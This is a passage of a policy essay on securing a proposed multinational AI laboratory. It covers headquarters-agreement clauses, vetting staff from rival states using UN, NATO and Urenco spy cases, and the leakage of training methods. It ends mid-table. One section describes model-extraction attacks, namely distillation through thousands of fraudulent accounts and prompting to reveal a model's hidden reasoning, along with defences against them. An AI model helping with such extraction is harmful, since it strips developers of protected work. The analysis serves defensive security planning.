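In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create what they called the first data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg state data centre. Luxembourg treats the space rather like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. If someone invaded Estonia or destroyed its computers, the government could keep working from the copies.

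A lab could make a similar arrangement with a second host and keep its access logs, contracts and inspection records there, so the main host could not erase the evidence of a theft or hold the only copy. A company whose data the lab had lost could then check what had happened. The lab could also restart more quickly if the main host cut its power or closed it down.

However, the data embassy was designed to stop data from disappearing, while a lab worries most that someone will copy its weights. Each additional complete copy gives thieves another building to attack and may tempt another host to take the weights. Luxembourg still provides the land, electricity and network, so Estonia relies on a promise of inviolability much like the one that protects international bodies. A lab should therefore store nothing in a data embassy that a single host could decrypt.

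### Clauses for a laboratory's agreement

The UN convention allows supplementary agreements that adjust its rules, and a new body could write its own from the start. A lab's headquarters agreement would need the usual immunities and several additions:

- The premises include every room that holds weights or the keys to decrypt them, whoever owns the building, as well as the lab's own cables and power equipment.
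- Weights and other digital files remain the lab's property wherever a copy turns up. If the host's police find a stolen copy, they seal it unread and call the lab.
- Fire crews may enter in an emergency, but the lab approves their members in advance, a guard goes with them and cameras record the visit. Nobody may remove a machine.
- Staff have no immunity for stealing weights or secrets. If anyone disputes whether an act was official, a panel decides within a few days, without members from the suspect's country or department.
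- Nobody with diplomatic immunity may enter the rooms where people can reach the weights. Delegates accept a search for electronic devices whenever they visit the rest of the lab.
- A joint team from the lab, the host and at least one other member state investigates every suspected theft. The host lets the foreign investigators work on its soil and holds any trial partly in private, to protect the secrets.
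- The lab tells all its members about a serious breach within, for example, 72 hours, and warns any company whose data may be affected. It accepts binding arbitration over their losses.
- The host makes spying on the lab a crime with the same maximum penalty as spying on the host itself. The law covers thieves who work for companies or criminals, and protects employees who report a danger.
- The host promises not to intercept the lab's communications or recruit its staff. Technicians from other members may inspect the ducts and neighbouring rooms without notice, because nobody could otherwise check the promise.
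- Members that make chips or software promise not to use sanctions or export controls against the lab or its staff. The lab keeps enough spare parts to survive a broken promise for a year or more.
- The lab may delete its weights or move them to another member's territory as soon as it suspects the host. The host may challenge this afterwards, but may not delay it. The lab would also need the technical means to do it, such as shutdown switches and split keys.

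A host might reject inspections of its ducts and neighbouring rooms, since they would let foreign technicians look for its surveillance equipment. The founders should ask for them anyway, while several countries are still competing to host the lab.

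## Who can vet staff drawn from rival states?

Vetting is an investigation of someone's past before they get access to secrets. It is meant to keep a thief from being hired, while immunity rules determine what happens to an engineer after she has stolen model weights. An international AI body has no security service of its own to vet staff, and some of the governments that could help are also the most likely to plant a spy.

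The United Nations has had to vet staff from rival states since 1945. Article 100 of its Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main considerations in hiring, with due regard to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. If the UN wants to hire a statistician from Moscow, only the Russian authorities can search police records, question her neighbours and confirm her degree. If the UN asks them to, they can give whatever answer suits them, and the statistician learns that her career depends on her government.

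Organisations have let a powerful member investigate staff, let each member clear its own citizens, or hardly checked staff at all.

### A powerful member investigates

In January 1953, when American politicians were hunting for communists in public life, President Harry Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans at the UN. Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* sets out the procedure. The UN secretary-general sent the State Department the name of every American who worked for the UN or might be hired. Investigators then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and local police, and contacted schools, former employers and referees. For internationally recruited staff, the FBI had to do a full field investigation. If an investigation found something damaging, the person could have a hearing and an appeal. A loyalty board then advised the secretary-general whether there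 was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the United States government.

No personnel office could match these inquiries. Similar inquiries in Brazil would probably have exposed Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian intelligence officer who invented a Brazilian childhood and won an internship at the International Criminal Court.

But loyalty to the United States was the wrong test for an international employer. An American who secretly gave UN documents to Washington would have passed easily, while an honest one could fail because of "sympathetic association" with a group on the attorney general's list. The order also didn't cover UN staff of other nationalities.

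The secretary-general was formally free to ignore the board's advice, but the UN was under heavy American pressure. It had already dismissed staff who refused to answer a grand jury's or Senate subcommittee's questions about communism and spying. In September 1953 the UN's own tribunal ruled eleven of these dismissals illegal. Widener, in *U.N. Judgment Day*, a hostile American pamphlet, describes the "surprise and indignation" this caused in the United States.

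The dispute then spread to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation in Paris. Its director-general did not renew the contracts of four Americans who had refused to appear before a loyalty board. They complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also heard UNESCO staff cases, and won in *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955) and three related judgments. The tribunal reasoned that the head of an international organisation may not help carry out one member government's policy. UNESCO asked the International Court of Justice (1956) whether the tribunal had the power to rule on such a matter. The court left that question unanswered, but advised that the tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases and that its judgments stood.

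American courts eventually ruled against the order as well. David Ozonoff, a doctor, had passed a full FBI investigation in 1970 to write a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO) on a six-month contract. The WHO wanted him back but would not hire him without a new check, so he sued. Breyer (1984), in *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the order was unlawful as applied to WHO applicants. Its criteria included advocating "revolution" or "sedition", words so vague that a person who wanted the job would avoid legal political speech. Breyer also noted that the WHO apparently had such an arrangement only with the United States.

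Breyer's ruling depended partly on the job. The government couldn't name any harm that might result from letting a doctor fight disease without a loyalty check. It could make a much stronger case for checking someone with access to a frontier model's weights, but it would still need narrower criteria, because Breyer relied on earlier decisions that protected even workers in defence plants.

### Each member clears its own citizens

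Under NATO's system of delegated vetting, each member state investigates and clears its own nationals, and the others accept the result. This avoids many of the disputes at UNESCO, because no government investigates another's citizens. It is also practical, since a country's own investigators know its registers and speak the language of the candidate's relatives. The system's weakness is that every member's secrets depend on the worst national vetting service.

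Herman Simm, a Russian agent, was in charge of protecting NATO secrets at Estonia's defence ministry, and his work included security clearances. Until his arrest in 2008, every other NATO member had been accepting assurances from an office where he held a senior post. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009 and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, started working at NATO's headquarters in Brussels in 1977. East German intelligence had recruited him as a student, and West Germany's security check missed this. He passed NATO documents to East Germany until it collapsed. Investigators identified him only afterwards, with the help of surviving East German intelligence records, and a German court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 1994. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had likewise joined the American atomic bomb project on a British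 clearance that the Americans accepted.

In these cases, the government that vouched for the spy was itself a victim. In a laboratory whose members include rivals, a government could knowingly vouch for its own intelligence officer. A certificate that only described him as loyal and reliable could even be true, since he would be loyal and reliable to the country that sent him. Delegated vetting therefore suits a group of allies, such as the Five Eyes countries among the founders in Forethought's plan. If China or Russia were a member, the other governments would be relying on a state that is likely to steal the weights or secrets to vet the staff it sends.

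The laboratory could not vet all its staff through American security clearances. RAND explains that a US government agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. The agency then investigates the applicant and decides whether to grant the clearance. An international body cannot grant one, and few Chinese or even French researchers would qualify.

### Hardly anyone checks

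The Soviet Union did not let its citizens apply for UN jobs directly. It lent officials to the UN for a few years at a time, an arrangement called secondment. The Heritage Foundation's *The Many Ways the U.N. Serves the USSR*, a critical paper from an American think tank, puts the average stay at five years and says every Soviet employee in the Secretariat was on secondment. It traces the practice to Article 101 of the UN Charter, under which the secretary-general appoints staff by General Assembly rules, and to the Assembly's decision to allow temporary appointments.

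*Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report prepared by American intelligence agencies, counts 773 Soviet citizens in the UN and its agencies in 1984, including 69 at the IAEA in Vienna. About a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, and the rest had to help the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, when asked.

The KGB had vetted these officials very carefully. It investigated every nominee and wrote false biographies for its own officers, and the Communist Party's Central Committee gave the final approval. The KGB also controlled the UN's information office in Moscow, which handled the applications. Once abroad, employees took instructions from the local Soviet mission and reported every contact with a foreigner. They also handed over their entire UN salaries and got back a smaller allowance. Article 100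 forbade the instructions, but the committee found that the UN had made no comprehensive effort to enforce its rules.

These figures come from agencies that opposed the KGB, and outsiders cannot check them. The general picture is still credible, because Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who was a UN under-secretary-general until he defected in 1978, described a similar system.

For an AI laboratory, the most worrying part of the Senate report is about the personnel department. Soviet officials there used staff records to pick out people the KGB might recruit. They also found UN jobs for existing agents and blocked promotions for colleagues who would not cooperate. The personnel director in Geneva, Gely Dneprovsky, could hire temporary staff locally without asking New York. He used this power to put Soviet citizens or their allies into important posts, from which they could later apply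 as internal candidates. An AI laboratory would be vulnerable to the same tactics if it vetted its scientists but not its recruiters.

According to the committee, Soviet officials at the IAEA also had legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases through jobs in the agency's libraries and research offices. When access is legitimate, there is no break-in for security staff to detect.

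The United States responded in 1986 by ordering the Soviet Union to cut its UN mission from 275 people to 170 over two years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, and by extending travel restrictions on Soviet-bloc diplomats to UN employees from the same countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Order for Soviet U.N. Staff Cut Long Planned, U.S. Says* describes the cut as part of a broad anti-espionage programme. The host could shrink a delegation and limit where UN staff travelled, but neither measure let it choose whom the UN employed.

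### AI researchers and their employers

Frontier AI companies already have a smaller version of this problem, because they hire from all over the world. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who had studied abroad, so it is not the share of foreign nationals. The companies do not publish their own figures.

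China is the largest foreign source of these researchers. Among people who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo cited in Just Security. Of the AI researchers educated in China, 72% worked at American institutions.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that companies cannot vet such people well enough on their own. Most commercial background checks cover only criminal records and previous employment, so they miss exploitable debts and meetings with foreign intelligence officers. The paper gives two kinds of evidence that this matters, and they call for different remedies.

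One is the case of Linwei Ding, who worked as an engineer at Google. An American court convicted him of stealing the company's AI trade secrets, thousands of pages in all, to help China. The files described Google's custom hardware and the software for training advanced AI on it. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded them to a personal account, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China. He had been at Google for several years before the uploads began, so even the most careful background check when he was hired might have found nothing, and Google needed to notice what he was doing with its files.

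The other is a North Korean scheme that uses stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote computing jobs at American companies. Accomplices in the United States sometimes kept rooms full of company laptops to make the workers appear to be in the country. A laboratory could stop most of this by interviewing people in person and making them work on site. Like the cases in The Hague, these two examples are weak evidence of how common spies are.

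*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, has the most detailed plan for preventing such thefts. An employer would assign every post one of five sensitivity levels, with the highest for staff who have custody of the weights. All staff would fill in a long questionnaire based on the one for American security clearances, and at the two highest levels investigators would also interview candidates and people who know them. The employer would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff would have to report their foreign contacts. Those at the highest level would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

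Some of this would not transfer well to a multinational laboratory. Engineers there would work with foreign colleagues every day, so a rule about reporting foreign contacts would produce many useless reports unless it was limited to officials, unexplained approaches and gifts. Just Security recommends borrowing tests for "substantive contacts" with suspect countries from American arms-export rules. These would also be hard to apply, because the members would first have to agree on a list of suspect countries that might include several of them.

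Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against the most capable states. They suggest that employers may need government help, which Gekker and colleagues also propose. An American company would obviously turn to the US government. An international laboratory would have to choose among its members' governments, which would revive the disputes of the 1950s.

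### How likely is it that a laboratory has a spy?

Keeping every spy out is hard even when each person with access is unlikely to be one. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people have access to a laboratory's secrets and each has a 0.5% chance of being an agent of some government. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them is an agent is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one agent is about 63%.

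| People with access | Chance that each is an agent | Chance of at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 helps as much as vetting that catches nine in ten agents. It is also much more reliable, because a laboratory can count the people on its access list but cannot measure how many agents its vetting misses.

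Nobody knows the true rate, and 0.5% could be far too low for a laboratory that held the world's best model. The rate among Soviet officials in the UN Secretariat was about 25%, if the Senate committee was right. The cases would not be independent either, since a service that got one agent in would use him to help others get in. The laboratory should assume that it has a spy and arrange its work so that one spy cannot do much harm.

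### Watching in pairs

The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive rooms. A lone agent would then have to steal in front of a witness, and an agent with an accomplice would have to get both of them into the room together.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 people work in these rooms and three are agents of the same service. If a computer picks two people at random, the first has a 3 in 100 chance of being an agent. If the first is an agent, the second has a 2 in 99 chance of being one too. The chance that both are agents is therefore 6/9,900, or about 0.06%.

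That is the chance for a single shift. Over 250 working days, the chance that two agents are paired at least once is about 14% with one random pair a day and about 78% with ten. The agents would also have to know about each other, and their service might prefer to keep them apart for safety. But one shared shift could be enough to copy the weights, so pairing is much weaker protection over a year than it seems on any one day.

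Pairing staff from rival countries can reduce the chance that two agents share a shift. Suppose 50 staff come from one group of countries and 50 from a rival group, and each pair must include one person from each. If all three agents belong to the first group, no two of them can share a shift. An honest partner from the rival group also has a motive to watch closely, because a theft would benefit a government that her own distrusts.

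The rule fails if the service recruits from the other side. With two agents in the first group and one in the second, the chance of a bad pair is 2/50 times 1/50, or 0.08%, slightly higher than if pairs were picked at random. Intelligence services routinely recruit foreigners. Rupp's wife, who also worked at NATO and helped him, was British. The Senate committee mentions Arne Treholt, a Norwegian diplomat who met his KGB handler in the UN library in New York. A Norwegian court convicted him of spying in 1985, though he denied it. A false nationality would also defeat the rule, since Cherkasov would have counted as a Brazilian.

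Two agents who can choose their shifts could get themselves paired by swapping with colleagues, or by calling in sick whenever the rota gave them an honest partner. American government guidance quoted in the SL5 draft suggests rotating the people who authorise sensitive actions, to make collusion harder. The laboratory could go further and have a computer draw the pairs at random just before each shift, ban swaps, and cancel the shift if anyone drops out. It would also have to secure the computer and vet whoever runs it, because an agent who controlled the draw could arrange the pairs.

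A witness also has to understand what she is watching. A guard from a rival country would notice someone plugging in a portable drive, but perhaps not a line of code that sent data to the wrong place. Both people should therefore be engineers who know the system, which makes pairing expensive. Pairing also puts a trained observer from every member beside its rivals' best staff, and that observer could learn a good deal by doing the job.

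### Excluding whole nationalities

Barring citizens of certain countries is much cheaper than investigating them. A serious argument for barring them is that even the most thorough investigation of a young researcher from Shanghai cannot show how she would respond if, three years later, the Chinese authorities used their legal power to demand her help or threatened her family.

On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to withhold two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Just Security explains that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official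 confirmed the government's letter to Anthropic.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass one model's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was too minor to justify the order. The government lifted the order on 30 June after negotiations, but could issue a similar one for another model.

This order affected allies as much as rivals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order encouraged other countries to build their own models. If an international laboratory had its machines in the United States, a similar letter could lock out most of its staff in an afternoon. The founders would need a promise in the headquarters agreement that the host will not restrict access by nationality, and a second site where work could continue if the host broke that promise.

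A ban also misses many spies. A NATO rule against employing Russians would not have stopped Simm, an Estonian who worked for Russia, or Rupp, a citizen of a member state. A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have excluded many honest researchers, some of whom might then have joined a Chinese competitor. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists insider threats and the balance between security and productivity among AI's "wicked problems", in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

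For an international body, losing legitimacy may be worse than losing talent. A member that pays for the laboratory but cannot send anyone near the weights has to trust the others about what the model can do and whether they have altered it. It would have good reason to leave or to steal the weights. The founders should therefore decide whose citizens they could accept in the sensitive rooms when they choose the members. If they could never accept a country's citizens there, they should not offer that country full membership and then exclude its people by a security rule. Such a country could still use the models and send staff to work on less sensitive research.

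### Dividing the job of vetting

If rivals do join, the least bad arrangement is probably one in which several governments contribute information but none decides whether to clear a candidate. The candidate's own government would supply records, the host would search its files, and the laboratory's investigators would interview the candidate and people who knew her at each stage of her life. Other members could send warnings. A small panel of laboratory staff from different countries would then decide, and the candidate could respond to the panel's objections.

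The panel would ask about debts, hidden employers, unexplained gaps and relatives whom a government could threaten. It would not ask about politics, so it could avoid the mistakes Breyer described. A home government could still forge a record, but the forgery would have to agree with what former classmates and foreign employers remembered. Other members might make false accusations to keep out a dissident or a talented competitor. The panel should give little weight to a warning without evidence, although that means it will sometimes ignore a true one from a service protecting its source.

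The vetting files would themselves be dangerous, because they would list every employee's debts, illnesses and vulnerable relatives, which a foreign intelligence service could use to recruit staff. The US government disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen millions of background-check records from its Office of Personnel Management. The laboratory should keep as little as it can, for example by recording the decision and destroying most of the interview notes. The few people with access to the files would need stricter checks than the engineers, because their job would be much like Simm's.

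## How does knowledge leave a joint project when the weights stay in place?

A multinational AI lab could vet its staff carefully and guard its model weights perfectly, yet still leak the knowledge another country needs to train an equivalent model. Engineers remember the methods when they return home, and anyone allowed to query the model can learn from its answers. Joint nuclear projects also struggled to contain knowledge, and historians now know a good deal about how it leaked.

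### Fuchs at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. At the end of 1943 he went to the United States with the British mission, a group of scientists lent to the American bomb project. In August 1944, still on his British security clearance, he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb.

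Fuchs learned the secrets he passed on by doing his job. He worked on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates, so he understood the design about as well as anyone. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a written description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Even if guards had searched his bag every evening, he could still have described the design from memory.

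The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and they needed able physicists of their own to use what Fuchs told them. A thief of AI methods needs chips and engineers, which are easier to come by because many countries already have some of both.

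### A translator in the Netherlands

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors need, and they can also make uranium for bombs.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself. *Part 1: the Khan Affair*, a blog post that summarises a British government file, explains that all three Urenco countries had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see the designs, but nobody asked them about Khan. The file is inconsistent about whether his clearance covered "secret" documents or only "restricted" ones. A security officer later had to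 retire for failing to inform the joint commission that should have approved Khan's access.

Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the Dutch planned to build at Almelo. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He spent several days in a part of the Urenco site called the "brain box", and people saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him and offered some of them trips to Pakistan. Security concerns led to his removal from the centrifuge project in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that year. From there he wrote to former colleagues for more information.

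A veteran of the programme recalled that the Dutch partner had been "in a hurry" to set up the German machine, according to Jack Boureston's history of centrifuges in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Officials also seem to have assumed that anyone with a clearance could see the designs. But a clearance only certified that Khan could be trusted with Dutch secrets, and whether a foreigner should learn to enrich uranium was a separate question for all three governments to decide. An AI lab could require every member's approval before anyone opens a training recipe, and have its computers block access until those approvals are on record. The rule would have to cover contractors too.

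Khan may not have taken the job to spy. The British file contains no sign that he did, and the blog post suggests that India's 1974 nuclear test gave him a reason to help his country. The file gives one government's view, and the post warns against relying on it alone. If that view is right, even excellent vetting in 1972 would have cleared him.

A Dutch government investigation from 1975 to 1980 concluded that Pakistan had obtained and copied the design of a Dutch centrifuge. Western intelligence agencies later determined that Pakistan had also built two German models, according to Boureston. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. Khan denied having passed the documents he took home to Pakistan.

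### What Pakistan passed on

By the time Pakistan tested several nuclear weapons in 1998, the centrifuge designs had already spread beyond Pakistan. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had begun a centrifuge programme in 1985 and received blueprints through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. Inspectors found that the machines at its Natanz plant derived from early Urenco models. After months of denials, Pakistan confirmed at the end of 2003 that Khan had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

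Libya achieved the least, although it bought the most equipment. By its own account, it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200 in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. When inspectors examined the parts and the machine shop in January 2004, after Libya had given up its weapons programme, everything was still in boxes. Libya had earlier failed to make a centrifuge even with a European expert's help. Pakistan did much better with drawings because it had Khan, who had seen the machines and knew which European firms made the parts.

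The evidence on North Korea was weaker at first. Khan reportedly admitted sending it designs, a few assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more, but in 2004 China still doubted that North Korea had an enrichment programme. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

### Eurochemic and the case against consortia

Eurochemic, a consortium of European countries, ran a plant in Belgium for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. As early as 1970 it published the plant's schematic blueprints, flow charts and operating results, so others could obtain them without spying. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Pollack, 2011), an arms control analyst's blog post, names Eurochemic as the source of North Korea's reprocessing technology. The plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test came from its reprocessing plant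 at Yongbyon. However, the United States and other countries had published the basic chemistry in the 1950s, so Eurochemic's reports probably saved North Korea time and mistakes rather than making the plant possible.

Pollack was replying to the physicist Frank von Hippel, who wanted multinational companies modeled on Urenco to do all uranium enrichment, so that no country could easily divert the uranium to weapons. Pollack asked whether there had ever been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation" than Urenco, whose technology had reached Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea.

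The list makes the record look slightly worse than it was, because one theft accounts for four of the six countries. Iran, Libya and North Korea all got Urenco's designs from Pakistan. Boureston reports a separate leak to Iraq in the 1980s, when at least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco, handed over blueprints, including a nearly complete set for an advanced carbon-fibre machine. An investigation in the 1990s found no evidence that any of Urenco's own employees had taken part.

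The Urenco partnership made Khan's theft easier, though Urenco's losses do not prove that joint ownership was to blame, since national programmes leak too. Khan could copy German designs in the Netherlands only because Germany had shared them with its partner, whose subcontractor handled them carelessly. Each new partner in an AI lab would add its own subcontractors, and a lapse by one of them could expose every other member's methods.

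### Centrifuges that the buyer may not open

Urenco's later practice suggests that countries can share a technology's product without sharing the technology. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes its enrichment plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes". The operator feeds in uranium and takes out enriched uranium, but has no access to the technology inside. A separate firm designs and makes the centrifuges. At the time, Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of that firm, and a committee of four governments had to ensure that these shareholders learned nothing classified beyond what they needed to run the plants safely.

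The boxes are not completely closed, because American nuclear regulators have seen some of the design to check that a plant is safe, and the workers who build the centrifuges have to know something about them. An AI lab would need the same two exceptions, for the safety inspectors who examine the model and the technicians who install it.

Hibbs and Rengifo consider these protections relatively robust and mention no thefts after the 1980s. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the seriousness of what Khan had done became clear only in 1979, four years after he left. The sealed plants also came too late to stop Iran or North Korea, which had copies of the older designs.

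Separating ownership from knowledge would suit a lab like the one in Forethought's plan, which would sell almost a quarter of its shares to other countries and companies. Investors could receive profits and access to the model without seeing how the lab trained it. In 2013, when Urenco's owners were considering a sale, the Dutch government went further and asked for the power to approve new shareholders, veto later sales and remove voting rights. The prospective buyers disliked these conditions.

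### Secrets that fit in a head

The design of the modern centrifuge had itself left a national programme with one of its engineers. Gernot Zippe, whom the Soviet Union detained after the Second World War, developed it there with other captured scientists. Boureston recounts that after Zippe left in 1956, he patented the design and worked on it for two years with American researchers in the United States. He reportedly had to reconstruct it from memory because the Soviet authorities had kept his notes.

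An algorithmic secret can be much shorter than a centrifuge design. It might be the best mixture of code and ordinary prose in the training data, or the fact that a promising approach stops working in large models. Knowing that an approach fails saves a rival months of experiments, and nobody could tell afterwards that the rival had used the information. A researcher may reveal it by accident if she looks doubtful when a friend at another lab describes a plan to try the approach.

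The value of such secrets depends on how much of AI's progress has come from better methods and how much from more computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how the company's models have improved since 2023. He thinks better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

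These figures are a problem for the threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in Forethought's draft treaty. A member that knew the best methods could apparently train a frontier model with a tenth as many operations, without needing approval. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on its other rule, which requires oversight to guard against automated AI research.

Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A country with the methods and only enough chips for one training run could therefore copy today's model but would struggle to develop the next one. Some improvements help only very large models, so a country with few chips would gain less from a stolen method than the original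 lab did.

A good part of what matters in a joint project may be its training data, and nobody can memorise a dataset of trillions of words. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup>, so the balance between data and recipes may be different at the frontier. A departing engineer can still remember how her colleagues collected and filtered the data, and repeat the work elsewhere.

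Developers treat their methods as valuable. When the research organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists protecting algorithmic secrets among its open research questions, separately from protecting weights.

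A multinational lab could divide its methods so that nobody knew all of them, but this protects better against individuals than against countries, which can combine what their staff know. Suppose the lab splits its training recipe into ten parts and each employee learns one. If a member state has 15 people there and the lab assigns them at random, together they will know about eight of the ten parts. To prevent this, the lab would have to limit how many parts any one country's staff could work on, and its research would slow down because colleagues could not discuss their problems freely.

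### Learning from the model's answers

A model that runs only on the lab's computers is the AI version of a sealed centrifuge. Members send it questions and get answers without getting access to the weights. But those answers can help to train another model, whereas enriched uranium does not teach anyone how to build a centrifuge.

In distillation, a developer collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The copy is usually weaker than the original and learns little about subjects the developer did not ask about. The developer also needs a decent model to start from, but it avoids much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers to hard questions look like.

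In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic has not shown how much the rival models gained. In the same month Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which would be better training material than the final answers alone.

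Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. A member state would not need false accounts. If 5,000 of its civil servants each asked the joint model 20 questions a day, they would collect 25 million answers in 250 working days, more than the three companies' combined total. The lab could not tell from the number of questions alone whether a ministry was using the model heavily or copying it.

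The lab could limit how many questions each member asks, hide the model's reasoning and look for sets of questions that cover a skill too systematically. Strict limits would annoy members, who joined to use the model. If staff did this search themselves, they would have to read what governments were asking, and a defence ministry would be unlikely to accept that from people who might work for a rival. An automatic monitor that reported only suspicious patterns would be easier to accept.

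For these reasons, a lab should assume that members with generous access can eventually copy a good part of what its model does. Distillation cannot copy abilities the shared version lacks, so the lab could keep the most dangerous ones out of it, for example by training that version without detailed material on biological weapons.

### What a departing member could still do

Britain left the Manhattan Project with experienced scientists but no bomb. In 1946 the United States passed the McMahon Act, which stopped it from sharing nuclear weapons secrets even with Britain. William Penney and other British veterans of Los Alamos then designed a plutonium bomb from what they remembered and could work out again. Fuchs, not yet suspected of spying, helped them until his arrest. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, after spending much of the intervening time building reactors and making the plutonium.

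A country that left an AI lab could move faster, because it might already own the chips. If a modern AI chip performs 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, Jupiter, the German supercomputer with 24,000 such chips, could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. The 100 million chip-hours a year reported for the European Future AI Initiative would be enough for one run of that size, with about 30% left for the laboratory's other work.

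This rough calculation leaves out the failed runs and experiments, and frontier training runs may also keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, although Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated the figures for Anthropic. But a wealthy member that left with 20 good engineers, a large collection of the joint model's answers and a national supercomputer could probably build something close to that model within a year or two. The departing member would then have no duty to keep the safeguards the members had agreed on.

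Its advantage would fade unless it kept up with new methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, estimates a factor of 16 to 60, based on the model that reached each level with the least computing power. It cites an older estimate of about three, which used data only up to 2023. The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $480 million today, roughly the price of the leading run of 2025, and assumes that the price of computing power stays the same.

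| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Cost of matching the model after one year | After two years |
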